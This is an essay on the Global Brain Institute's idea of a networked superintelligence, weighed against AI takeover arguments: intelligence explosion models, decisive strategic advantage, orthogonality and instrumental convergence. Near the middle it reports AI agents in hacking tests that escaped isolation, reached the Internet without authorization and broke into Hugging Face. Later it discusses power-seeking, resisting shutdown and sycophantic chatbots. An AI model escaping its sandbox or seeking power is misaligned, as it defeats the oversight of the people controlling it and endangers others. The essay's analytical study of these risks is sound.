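# The Global Brain Institute's view of distributed superintelligence and its place in AI risk debates

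## The institute, its theory and its ties to transhumanism

The Global Brain Institute is a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. It opened in 2012 with Francis Heylighen as director. Heylighen trained as a physicist and works in cybernetics, the study of how systems pursue goals in a changing environment. The institute studies the global brain, the network of all people, computers and communication links seen as one system that processes information and solves problems. Heylighen expects this system to become so capable that any single human mind will seem feeble by comparison.

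That sets the institute apart from much of the better-known debate about the risks of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped that debate, uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and machine intelligence rises rapidly. They want to solve alignment first, so that AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Heylighen also expects superintelligence, and fairly soon, but he locates it in the network and thinks its goals will be human goals because humans are among its parts.

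### From Principia Cybernetica to the institute

The theory rests on an idea of Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born computer scientist. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin described evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, in which separate systems become parts of a new system that coordinates them. Single cells became multicellular organisms this way. Cadell Last, then a member of the institute, writes such a transition as a sum, A1 + A2 + A3 = B, in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015) and counts three in human history so far. For him, as for Heylighen, the global brain would be the next one.

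In 1989 Turchin, Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project to apply this kind of thinking to computer networks. In *Francis Heylighen*, an admiring profile, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that the project's website went up in 1993 and was for a while among the largest on the Web. A mailing list called the Global Brain Group followed in 1996. At first it admitted only scientists who had published on the subject, about ten people, but they posted little, so the group let others in.

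The Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), the university's interdisciplinary research centre and the institute's parent, credits the institute's creation to a "substantial donation" from the foundation of Yuri Milner, a technology investor, but gives no figure. In *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019), Michael Peters lists the institute's aims: to develop a theory of the global brain, build a mathematical and simulation model of it, survey relevant technology, and study the effects on such things as education, democracy and peace.

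It is unclear whether the institute still operates as a separate body. On a July 2019 copy of his home page, *Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen (2019) named himself as its director and described Principia Cybernetica as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death. The newest of CLEA's representative publications on the global brain dates from 2020. CLEA merged with the university's logic and philosophy of science group in 2024 and names Heylighen as research director of the merged centre. Both CLEA and Heylighen are therefore still active, but there are fewer signs of the institute's own activity after 2020. Others still discuss the idea. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) argues that AI systems will join users, cloud platforms and connected devices into one or more global brain networks. She is much more concerned than Heylighen about who would control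 them.

### How the network would become more intelligent

The first step is easier communication. Competitors that get more output from the same input tend to win, and their rivals copy the method or disappear. Over time this reduces what Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, calls friction, the loss of matter, energy or information on the way from cause to effect. He estimates that a letter carried on horseback for a month moved information at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, and fibre-optic cables carry billions. Low friction also makes chains of cause and effect longer. A story passed on by word of mouth degrades after a few retellings, while a forwarded email reaches the last reader intact.

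Longer chains bring more strangers into contact, and these strangers hinder as well as help each other. According to Heylighen, the way problems travel between them turns this contact into problem-solving. In a 2014 talk whose summary PESA Agora reprints, he models people and devices as agents joined by links of different strengths. The links carry "challenges", which are problems, opportunities or questions that an agent must process to gain a benefit or avoid a penalty. A link grows stronger each time an agent benefits from a challenge that arrived over it, and useless links weaken. As a result, problems increasingly reach agents that can deal with them.

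Heylighen uses stigmergy, a term from the study of termites, for cooperation that works through traces left in a shared environment, without anyone needing to plan it. An ant that finds food leaves a scented trail, other ants follow and reinforce it, and the colony ends up with a network of trails that no ant planned. Animals crossing a field flatten the grass into a path, which then guides them. Heylighen describes this as a medium turning into a mediator. His human examples are Wikipedia, where one person's half-finished page prompts the next person to improve it, and Google's PageRank, which ranks pages by the links that thousands of unconnected authors have made to them.

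Distributed intelligence in this sense, an ability that belongs to a network but to no single part of it, plainly exists. It is harder to show that more of it would amount to superintelligence, because ranking and routing help people find answers that somebody already has. Heylighen recognizes this gap and distinguishes trails that sort existing options from changes to the medium that open up new ones.

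Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen gave an earlier and bolder answer in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). They described a series of metasystem transitions in which the Web would first learn, then think, and then reach "metarationality", the ability to create new concepts and rules. Their running example is a dog that licks mirrors. At the thinking stage, a search program moves from "dog" to "animal" and from "mirror" to "glass", and finds an explanation that the owner's keywords would have missed. At the last stage, software finds that most mirror-licking dogs on record had a certain nervous disease, and infers a symptom that no vet had written down. But this last step is data mining, a branch of AI, so machines do a good part of the work at the stage where the network is meant to surpass its users.

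### The learning web

Heylighen and Bollen tested the first rung of the ladder. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, they ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) gives the full report.

They took the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts and gave each noun its own page. Every possible link between two nouns started with a small random strength. A visitor landed on a random noun, saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, and clicked on the one that seemed most closely associated. A "more words" button showed the next ten. Choosing a word opened its page, with its own ten links, and the visitor continued until they got bored, on average after about ten clicks.

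After each click the program adjusted the strengths by three rules. Suppose a visitor goes from *cat* to *dog* to *garden*:

| Rule | Links that gain strength | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | *cat* to *dog*, *dog* to *garden* | 1 |
| Transitivity | *cat* to *garden* | 0.5 |
| Symmetry (second run only) | *dog* to *cat*, *garden* to *dog* | 0.3 |

The frequency rule strengthens links that people use. The transitivity and symmetry rules introduce links that nobody has clicked yet, and if visitors ignore the poor ones, those links fall in the ranking. The three rules are modeled on Darwinian evolution, with transitivity and symmetry providing variation and frequency providing selection.

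Each run attracted more than 600 people. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants as "several thousands", but the body gives a total of about 1,200. The links improved quickly. At the start, the page for *mind* led to *table*, *order*, *figure* and *party*. After 4,200 clicks across the network, it led to *thought*, *idea*, *knowledge* and *view*. In the second run, the nouns settled into nine clusters that were easy to label, including time, space, society and a large one for cognition. At least six of the 20 strongest links first gained strength through transitivity or symmetry, and only later through people's clicks. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the runs had different visitors and different random starting points.

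In the first run, almost every path ended in the same group of heavily linked words, called an attractor. Words outside the group got few visits and stayed badly connected. The symmetry rule eased this problem in the second run because each strong link into the group now created a weaker link out of it.

A few local rules, with no editor, can therefore turn a random network into a fair map of what its users associate with what. That was a real finding for 1995, and recommendation systems have since done something similar. But the network was still far from a brain. It solved no problem, and any one of the English-speaking visitors could have supplied the associations in its map, so the test couldn't show a group outdoing its members. The researchers also never checked whether people found anything faster on a reorganized network, and they acknowledge that two runs are not an adequate sample.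 Bollen and Heylighen's follow-up, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, adds a simulation and reports reliable and valid results, but validity there means matching the users' mental model, which still tests learning rather than problem-solving.

The main obstacle was scaling up the scheme, which required changes to the protocols web servers use to communicate. By 2007, Heylighen acknowledged that nobody had implemented it across the whole Web. Companies built the nearest equivalents on their own servers and kept the algorithms secret.

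### Goertzel, Vinge and the singularity

From the start, Heylighen's closest partner outside Brussels was Goertzel, a transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings well beyond their physical and mental limits, and many of them expect a "singularity", a point at which progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows. In 1996 Goertzel proposed a "WorldWideBrain" made of intelligent programs spread across the Web, and he and Heylighen started the Global Brain Group the same year. Heylighen liked the ambition, but in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* he complains that no proposal he had read, Goertzel's included, made clear how such a network would learn, think or discover anything. He offers his work with Bollen as a start.

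The contacts continued for two decades. Partly at Goertzel's suggestion, Heylighen held the first Global Brain Workshop in Brussels in 2001. Goertzel interviewed him in 2011 for *h+ Magazine*, published by the transhumanist organization Humanity+, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried the interview. An interview with Joslyn, *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain*, followed a year later (Joslyn, 2012). Humanity+ Press then published Heylighen's long chapter "Return to Eden?" in a volume Goertzel co-edited, and Last's 2015 paper appeared in the IEET's journal.

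The 2011 interview is the best record of how the two men disagreed. Heylighen told Goertzel that he believed in a near-term singularity if that meant a radically more intelligent global brain, but not in the near-term arrival of superintelligent, autonomous computers or in progress accelerating towards infinite speed. In his 2007 paper, he had extrapolated a growth curve to a singularity around 2040. By 2011 he expected an S-curve, with fast growth that levels off, and he suspected that the levelling had begun around 2000 because people could no longer absorb the changes.

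Goertzel saw the global brain as an environment in which more advanced AI would develop. He expected someone, possibly his own team, to build a human-level artificial general intelligence on a modest network of computers within a few decades. That system would connect to the global brain and come to dominate it, and eventually some of these systems would leave humanity behind. Heylighen replied that the knowledge on the Internet mattered more than the program drawing on it. Without "trillions of (mostly) human generated data", he said, a local AI couldn't solve many real-life problems. He cited Watson, IBM's question-answering system, as an example of clever software that relied on an enormous store of human text. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up, whereas a real general intelligence would use what it read to form new ideas.

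Large language models have since lent some support to both views. They depend on text written by many millions of people, as Heylighen's view emphasises. But a trained model holds much of that knowledge on one company's servers, and it can do a great deal there without further input from the rest of humanity. Heylighen thought the location of the hardware "rather irrelevant", but it matters quite a lot to the question of who controls a system. He developed the case against a solitary AI in a 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Goertzel, who reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, has moved some way towards the institute's view. In a later statement, he says that the global brain, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot", will become superintelligent.

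Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the singularity famous, always thought that computer networks combined with humanity could bring it about. His other possible paths were AI, the amplification of individual human minds, biomedical improvement and fine-grained networks of embedded devices. For a time he thought the combination of networks and humanity had the most obvious successes. But he wrote of group minds in the plural. He pictured them as a new kind of animal, differing in size, goals and government, some of them malignant, and he particularly feared a large nationalistic one.

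Heylighen expects a single global brain, and in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* he considers a split into rival ones very unlikely. His evidence is the Cold War, in which the bloc that fell behind came under pressure to open up to the other. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim. Several competing group minds would pose most of the dangers that a single harmonious one is meant to remove.

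Last drew the sharpest contrast between the global brain and the AI singularity of popular discussion, in which machines overtake human thought and humans may no longer have a role. The P2P Foundation's *Global Brain Singularity*, a summary of his 2020 book, describes his alternative as a future metasystem of human civilization with a "qualitatively higher coherence of order". People remain part of it and, Last hopes, become freer through it. Both camps expect a leap this century, explain it in evolutionary terms, and look favorably on brain implants, which Heylighen and Bollen were already discussing in 1996. They disagree about whether humans will be part of the new intelligence or be succeeded by it.

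### The objection to the organism metaphor

Heylighen calls global society a superorganism, a living system whose members are themselves organisms. The Internet is its nervous system, and industry is its metabolism, turning ore and oil into goods and waste. This reminds many people of an ant heap, or of the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs individuals into a collective mind. Because cells have no rights and the body sheds them as needed, a theory that treats people as cells sounds like a justification for totalitarianism.

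In the FAQ, he answers that a global brain needs people to differ. If everyone made the same choices, the network would be no smarter than one person, just as ants that never strayed from the trail would starve once the known food ran out. He adds that common rules can increase freedom, as traffic rules do by letting people drive anywhere safely, and that the intelligent web "only gives advice, which you can take or leave". He also told Goertzel that people would get as much freedom as they wanted, since they could take the first suggestion or scroll down the list as long as they liked.

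The argument about diversity shows that a network of identical people would be stupid, but not that a network will keep its people different. The 1995 experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will. Under the first set of rules, traffic drained into one cluster and the rest of the network withered. A better rule helped, but the designers had to notice the problem and add it. Most people also saw only the first list of ten words, as only about one in four asked for a second. Heylighen's partial defence is that a learning web only adds links and leaves an author's own links alone. This protects what is on the page more than what people actually see.

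The claim about freedom is weaker, because Heylighen's own theory gives reasons to doubt it. In 2007 he wrote that the mediator will "not only facilitate, but direct, and eventually control, interactions" to get the most out of cooperation. The FAQ says that those who join will gain such an advantage that others "will have to imitate them", so following the network's advice would not really be optional. Goertzel argued in 2011 that a well-organized intelligence that shapes people's unconscious choices leaves them less free than a chaotic environment does, even if they feel no difference. He added that a society that grows up with it may produce fewer people who want to question it. Heylighen answered that culture already does this to everyone, and that a global brain could at least explain its suggestions. But he conceded that Google and Amazon don't explain theirs, and called commercial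 secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain. His model supports the modest conclusion that people can coordinate without becoming alike. The claim that integration makes them freer rests on a hope about how the network will be designed and governed.

David Ronfeldt, a political scientist long at the RAND Corporation, also objects to the metaphor. He argues that looking for a society's organs distracts from its forms of organization, which matter more. His own theory distinguishes tribes, hierarchical institutions, markets and networks. Heylighen's favourite examples support Ronfeldt's argument. Wikipedia and Google both count as parts of the planetary nervous system, but volunteers run Wikipedia openly, while a corporation runs Google for profit and out of public view. Peters makes a similar complaint about the Internet's physical cables, whose ownership the metaphor leaves out. By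 the figures he cites, undersea cables carry 99% of Internet data traffic, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were rapidly buying into them.

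## Could one AI pull ahead of everyone else?

Nick Bostrom set out the standard account of how a single AI could take control of the world in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a chain of four steps. An AI system first passes a threshold, the "crossover", beyond which its own work improves it more than its developers' work does. It then improves quickly. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Finally it uses the lead and establishes a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. (A singleton doesn't have to be an AI. A world government would also count.)

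Bostrom models the speed of the second step as the effort and skill put into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI supplies the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter, its intelligence grows even faster and, mathematically, reaches infinity in a finite time.

The third step depends on how close the leading project's rivals are. Bostrom looked at past technology races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the space rocket, and found that the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in days would therefore probably finish before the next project had started. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably keep pace. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

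A large lead over rivals doesn't automatically result in world domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely to use such an advantage, because it might lack people's aversion to risk and the internal divisions of a government.

### Networks in Bostrom's account

Bostrom lists better networks and organizations as one of five paths to superintelligence. It would lead to a collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current system across many general fields. He suggests that humanity may already be close to one by Pleistocene standards, since the population has grown perhaps a thousandfold. Such a collective does best on problems that split easily into parts, like building a space shuttle.

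He also asks whether the Internet might one day "wake up", though he doesn't expect this to happen by accident. In the version he finds more plausible, many people spend years improving search, data formats and software agents, until one last missing piece turns the Internet into a superintelligence. In that case, the path through networks would have merged with the path through AI.

On the whole, he expected better networks to raise humanity's problem-solving ability gradually, and machine intelligence to go much further. His main reason is that computer hardware is faster than the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Better communication speeds up the messages between people but doesn't make them think faster. Software is also easy to copy and edit, and copies can share memories and goals.

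### The brain in a vat

Two years before Bostrom's book, Heylighen argued that a solitary AI would never get that far. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replies to an article by David Chalmers, who had argued that if people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build a better one, and so on until the machines are far more intelligent than we are. For safety, Chalmers suggested developing such systems inside a sealed simulation. Heylighen compares an AI sealed in this way to the brain in a vat, a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain without a body.

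His first argument is that a brain in a vat would never become very intelligent. He holds the situated and embodied view of cognition, that intelligence depends on "high-bandwidth, sensory-motor interaction with the outside world". People and animals act, see what happens and correct themselves thousands of times a day, rather than working everything out in their heads. A closed system can't do this because it gets no feedback from outside.

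Large language models partly fit the embodied view, since the human text they learned from is a huge record of people's dealings with the world. But they became good at a wide range of intellectual work with no bodies and very little interaction of their own during that training, so a system can learn far more from second-hand experience than the embodied view suggests.

Mathematics is the hardest case for Heylighen. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November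 2026). Claude did not work in isolation, since it had learned from centuries of human mathematics and Alpöge guided the approach, by his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). But it did not need rich sensory experience to help find the proof.

It did need feedback, so a weaker version of Heylighen's argument still holds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding relies on models making their own attempts and learning from whether they succeed. A computer can supply this feedback quickly and cheaply. In biology, an AI may have to wait for slower and noisier results from real experiments. Models have also been slow to learn from practice within a task. According to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as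 much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of the same board game. So Heylighen identified a real weakness, but developers are now reducing it.

Developers also give their systems tools, such as web browsers and the ability to run code, so the AI that people worry about is not much like a sealed box. In 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents on tests of hacking ability, each isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the Internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had tools and human training data, so they don't refute Heylighen's theory of intelligence. But if intelligence does need contact with the world, developers have a strong reason to provide it, and his first argument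 gives no reassurance about an AI that already has it.

### Whether self-improvement runs out

Heylighen's second argument is that self-improvement in a closed system soon brings diminishing returns. Chalmers's reasoning relies on each machine designing the next, but Heylighen points out that repeating an operation on its own result doesn't necessarily lead to anything large. For example, taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, then about 3.16, then about 1.78, and the results keep getting closer to 1.

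His other example, which is closer to engineering, is a program that makes itself 2 times faster in the first round, another 1.3 times faster in the second and another 1.1 times faster in the third. It then runs at 2 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.9, times its original speed. If the extra gain keeps shrinking by about two-thirds each round, the total speedup levels off near 3.

The arithmetic is right, but it only illustrates what convergence looks like. Heylighen chose the numbers, and other numbers can give different results. Speed-ups of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 also shrink every time, yet the combined speed-up goes 2, 3, 4, 5, and keeps growing without limit if the pattern continues. The examples also leave out how long each round takes. A 10% gain matters far more if it takes an hour than if it takes a year.

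Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put time at the centre in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers. Each one writes one paper a month, and enough papers double the software's efficiency, so that twice as many AI researchers fit on the same machines. The next doubling always takes more papers than the last. What matters is how many more:

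| Doubling | AI researchers at work | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, about 1.1 months |

Returns diminish in both cases, but progress slows down in one and explodes in the other. The main gap in Heylighen's argument is that he infers a ceiling from diminishing returns, which aren't enough to imply one. Even the slow case has no ceiling in this model, since the doublings continue at longer and longer intervals.

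Economists express the difference with a number called the returns to research, r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define r by how much software efficiency grows when research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Even with r at 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would become about 30 times better in a bit under a year if the first doubling took one month. In Heylighen's example, the improvement stops at about 3 times.

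Unlike the numbers in Heylighen's examples, r is something researchers can try to measure. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They then work out what that would mean. Let A be the quality of AI software, and assume that the number of effective AI researchers rises in proportion to it. Then:

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1)

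Here c is a constant, λ measures how much more progress extra researchers bring, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and r is the ratio λ/β. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as today.

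That result is much less certain than the equation makes it look. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more computers. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed, a range that includes both a slowdown and an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't set off an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

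A more practical version of Heylighen's first argument applies here. An AI improving itself needs to run experiments, which take computers, data and time, and more thinking can only partly replace these. Heylighen is also right that improvement must stop somewhere, since r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. But nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are, and Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think they are close.

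### How much AI research AI already does

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. It doesn't yet, but its share has grown fast. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code is only part of research, but Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

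One of Anthropic's tests resembles Heylighen's speed-up example. The company gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The results show that a ceiling of 3 times was far too low for this kind of work, but they don't show one AI improving itself round after round, because every model starts from the same code.

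AI does much worse when nobody has told it what to look for. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training method that matched one human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Their colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also tried models on 11 tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met the group's standards and that models fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

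Anthropic got a more encouraging result on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. AI is now very good at improving a score that someone else has defined, but much less reliable at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

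So the first step in Bostrom's chain hasn't happened yet, but it may not be far off. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level an intelligence explosion would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, so the step may be hard to recognize when it comes.

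### A lead over rivals

Heylighen's third argument would hold even if an AI succeeded in improving itself. He argues that any advance that makes a stand-alone AI smarter is also available to the global brain, which has billions of people and all their other machines as well. However fast the AI improves, the network improves with it, so in his view the AI never catches up.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals, so an AI or its owner would have to outdo the people and machines that would resist it. The global brain can by definition do at least as much as any AI connected to it, but that doesn't rule out such a lead, because the global brain includes the AI itself. In 1945 the world as a whole was more capable than the United States, because it included the United States, and this gave no protection to countries without the bomb.

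The argument also depends on advances spreading. Some do, but companies have good reasons to keep their best methods secret, as search companies did with the algorithms closest to Heylighen's learning web. The people who build a new AI system are also usually its first users.

An intelligence made of many cooperating minds also doesn't have to include everyone. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If one researcher's daily work takes roughly 500,000 tokens, that output would equal the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI matches experts at today's running costs. This workforce would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, owned by a single company.

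The argument therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is, and at present it is not very far ahead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both stood at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) later reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic had moved ahead with a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The order also depends on the field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that when GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

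Models that anyone can download aren't far behind either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to reach scores that the best closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The longer lead there is worrying because Chan and colleagues give cybersecurity as their example of a field where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

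For now, these figures support Heylighen's view. Advances spread, and no developer is close to dominating the others. But if progress sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and the followers still took 93 days to catch up, the leader would be ahead by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The followers might copy faster too, if the leader's methods leaked and they had enough computers to use them. Public scores would be a poor guide to the size of the lead, because they cover only the models that companies choose to release.

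## Would an advanced AI seek power?

A large lead is dangerous only if the AI that has it, or the people who control that AI, would use it against everyone else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) combined two claims to argue that an AI might do this even if nobody had designed it to be hostile.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which can be used for silly or terrible ends as well as good ones. His standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

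The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. An agent will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the goal, becomes smarter and gets more resources. People could switch the paperclip AI off, and their bodies contain material it could use, so it would have reasons to get rid of them even if it bore them no ill will. Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent it from seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, for as long as it had no better use for them.

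Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been making much the same argument for years. He puts more weight than Bostrom on how easily a stated goal misses what people care about. In a 2011 paper he imagined an AI that is supposed to maximize human happiness but measures it by counting smiles, and so fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. He is also much more certain of the outcome than Bostrom, and he and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

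The orthogonality thesis on its own doesn't justify that certainty. LessWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the forum Yudkowsky founded, presents it as a claim about which designs are possible. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip. We could easily work out how to make a lot of them, and we would still eat and do science along the way. An AI could reason the same way without being paid. That is a good argument that such an AI could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

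Claims about instrumental convergence also need care, because an agent may find something useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

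Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He models an agent that always does what best serves its goals, assumes we know nothing about those goals, and asks which options the agent would choose under most possible goals. Often there is no answer. For example, whether a newspaper or a power station gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to do. But the prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The case for worry is therefore strongest for an AI with a decisive lead. Bostrom himself allows that an agent among equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources.

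### Intelligence without fixed goals

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute reject the idea of intelligence behind this debate. They start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's widely used definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and object that it takes the goals as given. Before an agent can solve a problem, some process must make it a problem for that agent, and they regard that process as the more general kind of intelligence.

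They call it open-ended intelligence and locate it in a population of agents that gradually learn to coordinate. They write its amount at time t as:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

Here P is the population, I measures how well its members' behavior fits together, and OC measures how many different things the whole can do. Intelligence needs a balance, because behavior doesn't fit together if everyone acts independently, and the whole has few interesting behaviors left if everyone acts alike. This is close to Heylighen's argument that a global brain needs people to differ.

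On this view, the process also produces values. In a market, for example, sellers may start with very different prices for the same thing and end up with similar ones as information spreads. This is a plausible account of how goals can form, but it doesn't show that the goals will be good. Self-organization can also produce something harmful, such as the mutated cell Weinbaum and Veitas mention, which turns cancerous and is then as stable as a healthy one.

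In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) used their paper against both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He argued that the two men picture AI as a reward-maximizer, a system that does whatever earns it the highest score. If he is right, the paperclip and smiley-face scenarios are problems with one way of building AI, and a system that absorbed complex human values by interacting with people might avoid them.

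This was a fair objection in 2015, but developers have since combined the two approaches. They first train a language model on an enormous amount of human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The resulting systems know a great deal about human values, but reward also shapes their behavior.

Goertzel also accused both men of treating possible outcomes as likely. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. Real AI systems, he argued, won't be random picks from the space of all possible minds, because people will build and teach them. He was right that the orthogonality thesis can't supply a probability. But he had no better basis for low odds than Bostrom had for high ones, and he admitted that his optimism was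 an intuition he couldn't prove.

Goertzel doubted that powerful AI systems would care about self-preservation. He thought that in a contest between them, the winners would be the systems that built the most powerful successors they could, whether or not those successors resembled them. He meant this argument to be comforting, but humans would hardly be safer in a contest that selected for power.

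Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", so nobody can seriously separate them. Yet he agreed that forcing rigid goals on intelligent machines would be "a very dangerous path". Bostrom would say the same, and much of his disagreement with Weinbaum is about whether developers will force such goals on machines.

### Drives and assigned goals

Heylighen developed a similar position in far more detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), starting with living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection favored organisms with an internal sense of what helps and what harms them. An animal that tastes a bitter berry, for example, can spit it out without having to learn from being poisoned. Evolution added more such checks, which in humans now range from pain and hunger to social norms. Competition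 for scarce resources also produced selfishness and the urge to dominate.

An AI has no such history. If the electricity fails, it stops, and the data center's staff must restart it. Its goals come from its users, and the systems that survive are the ones people find useful. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive rather than domineering. He worries more about chatbots that please users by confirming their delusions.

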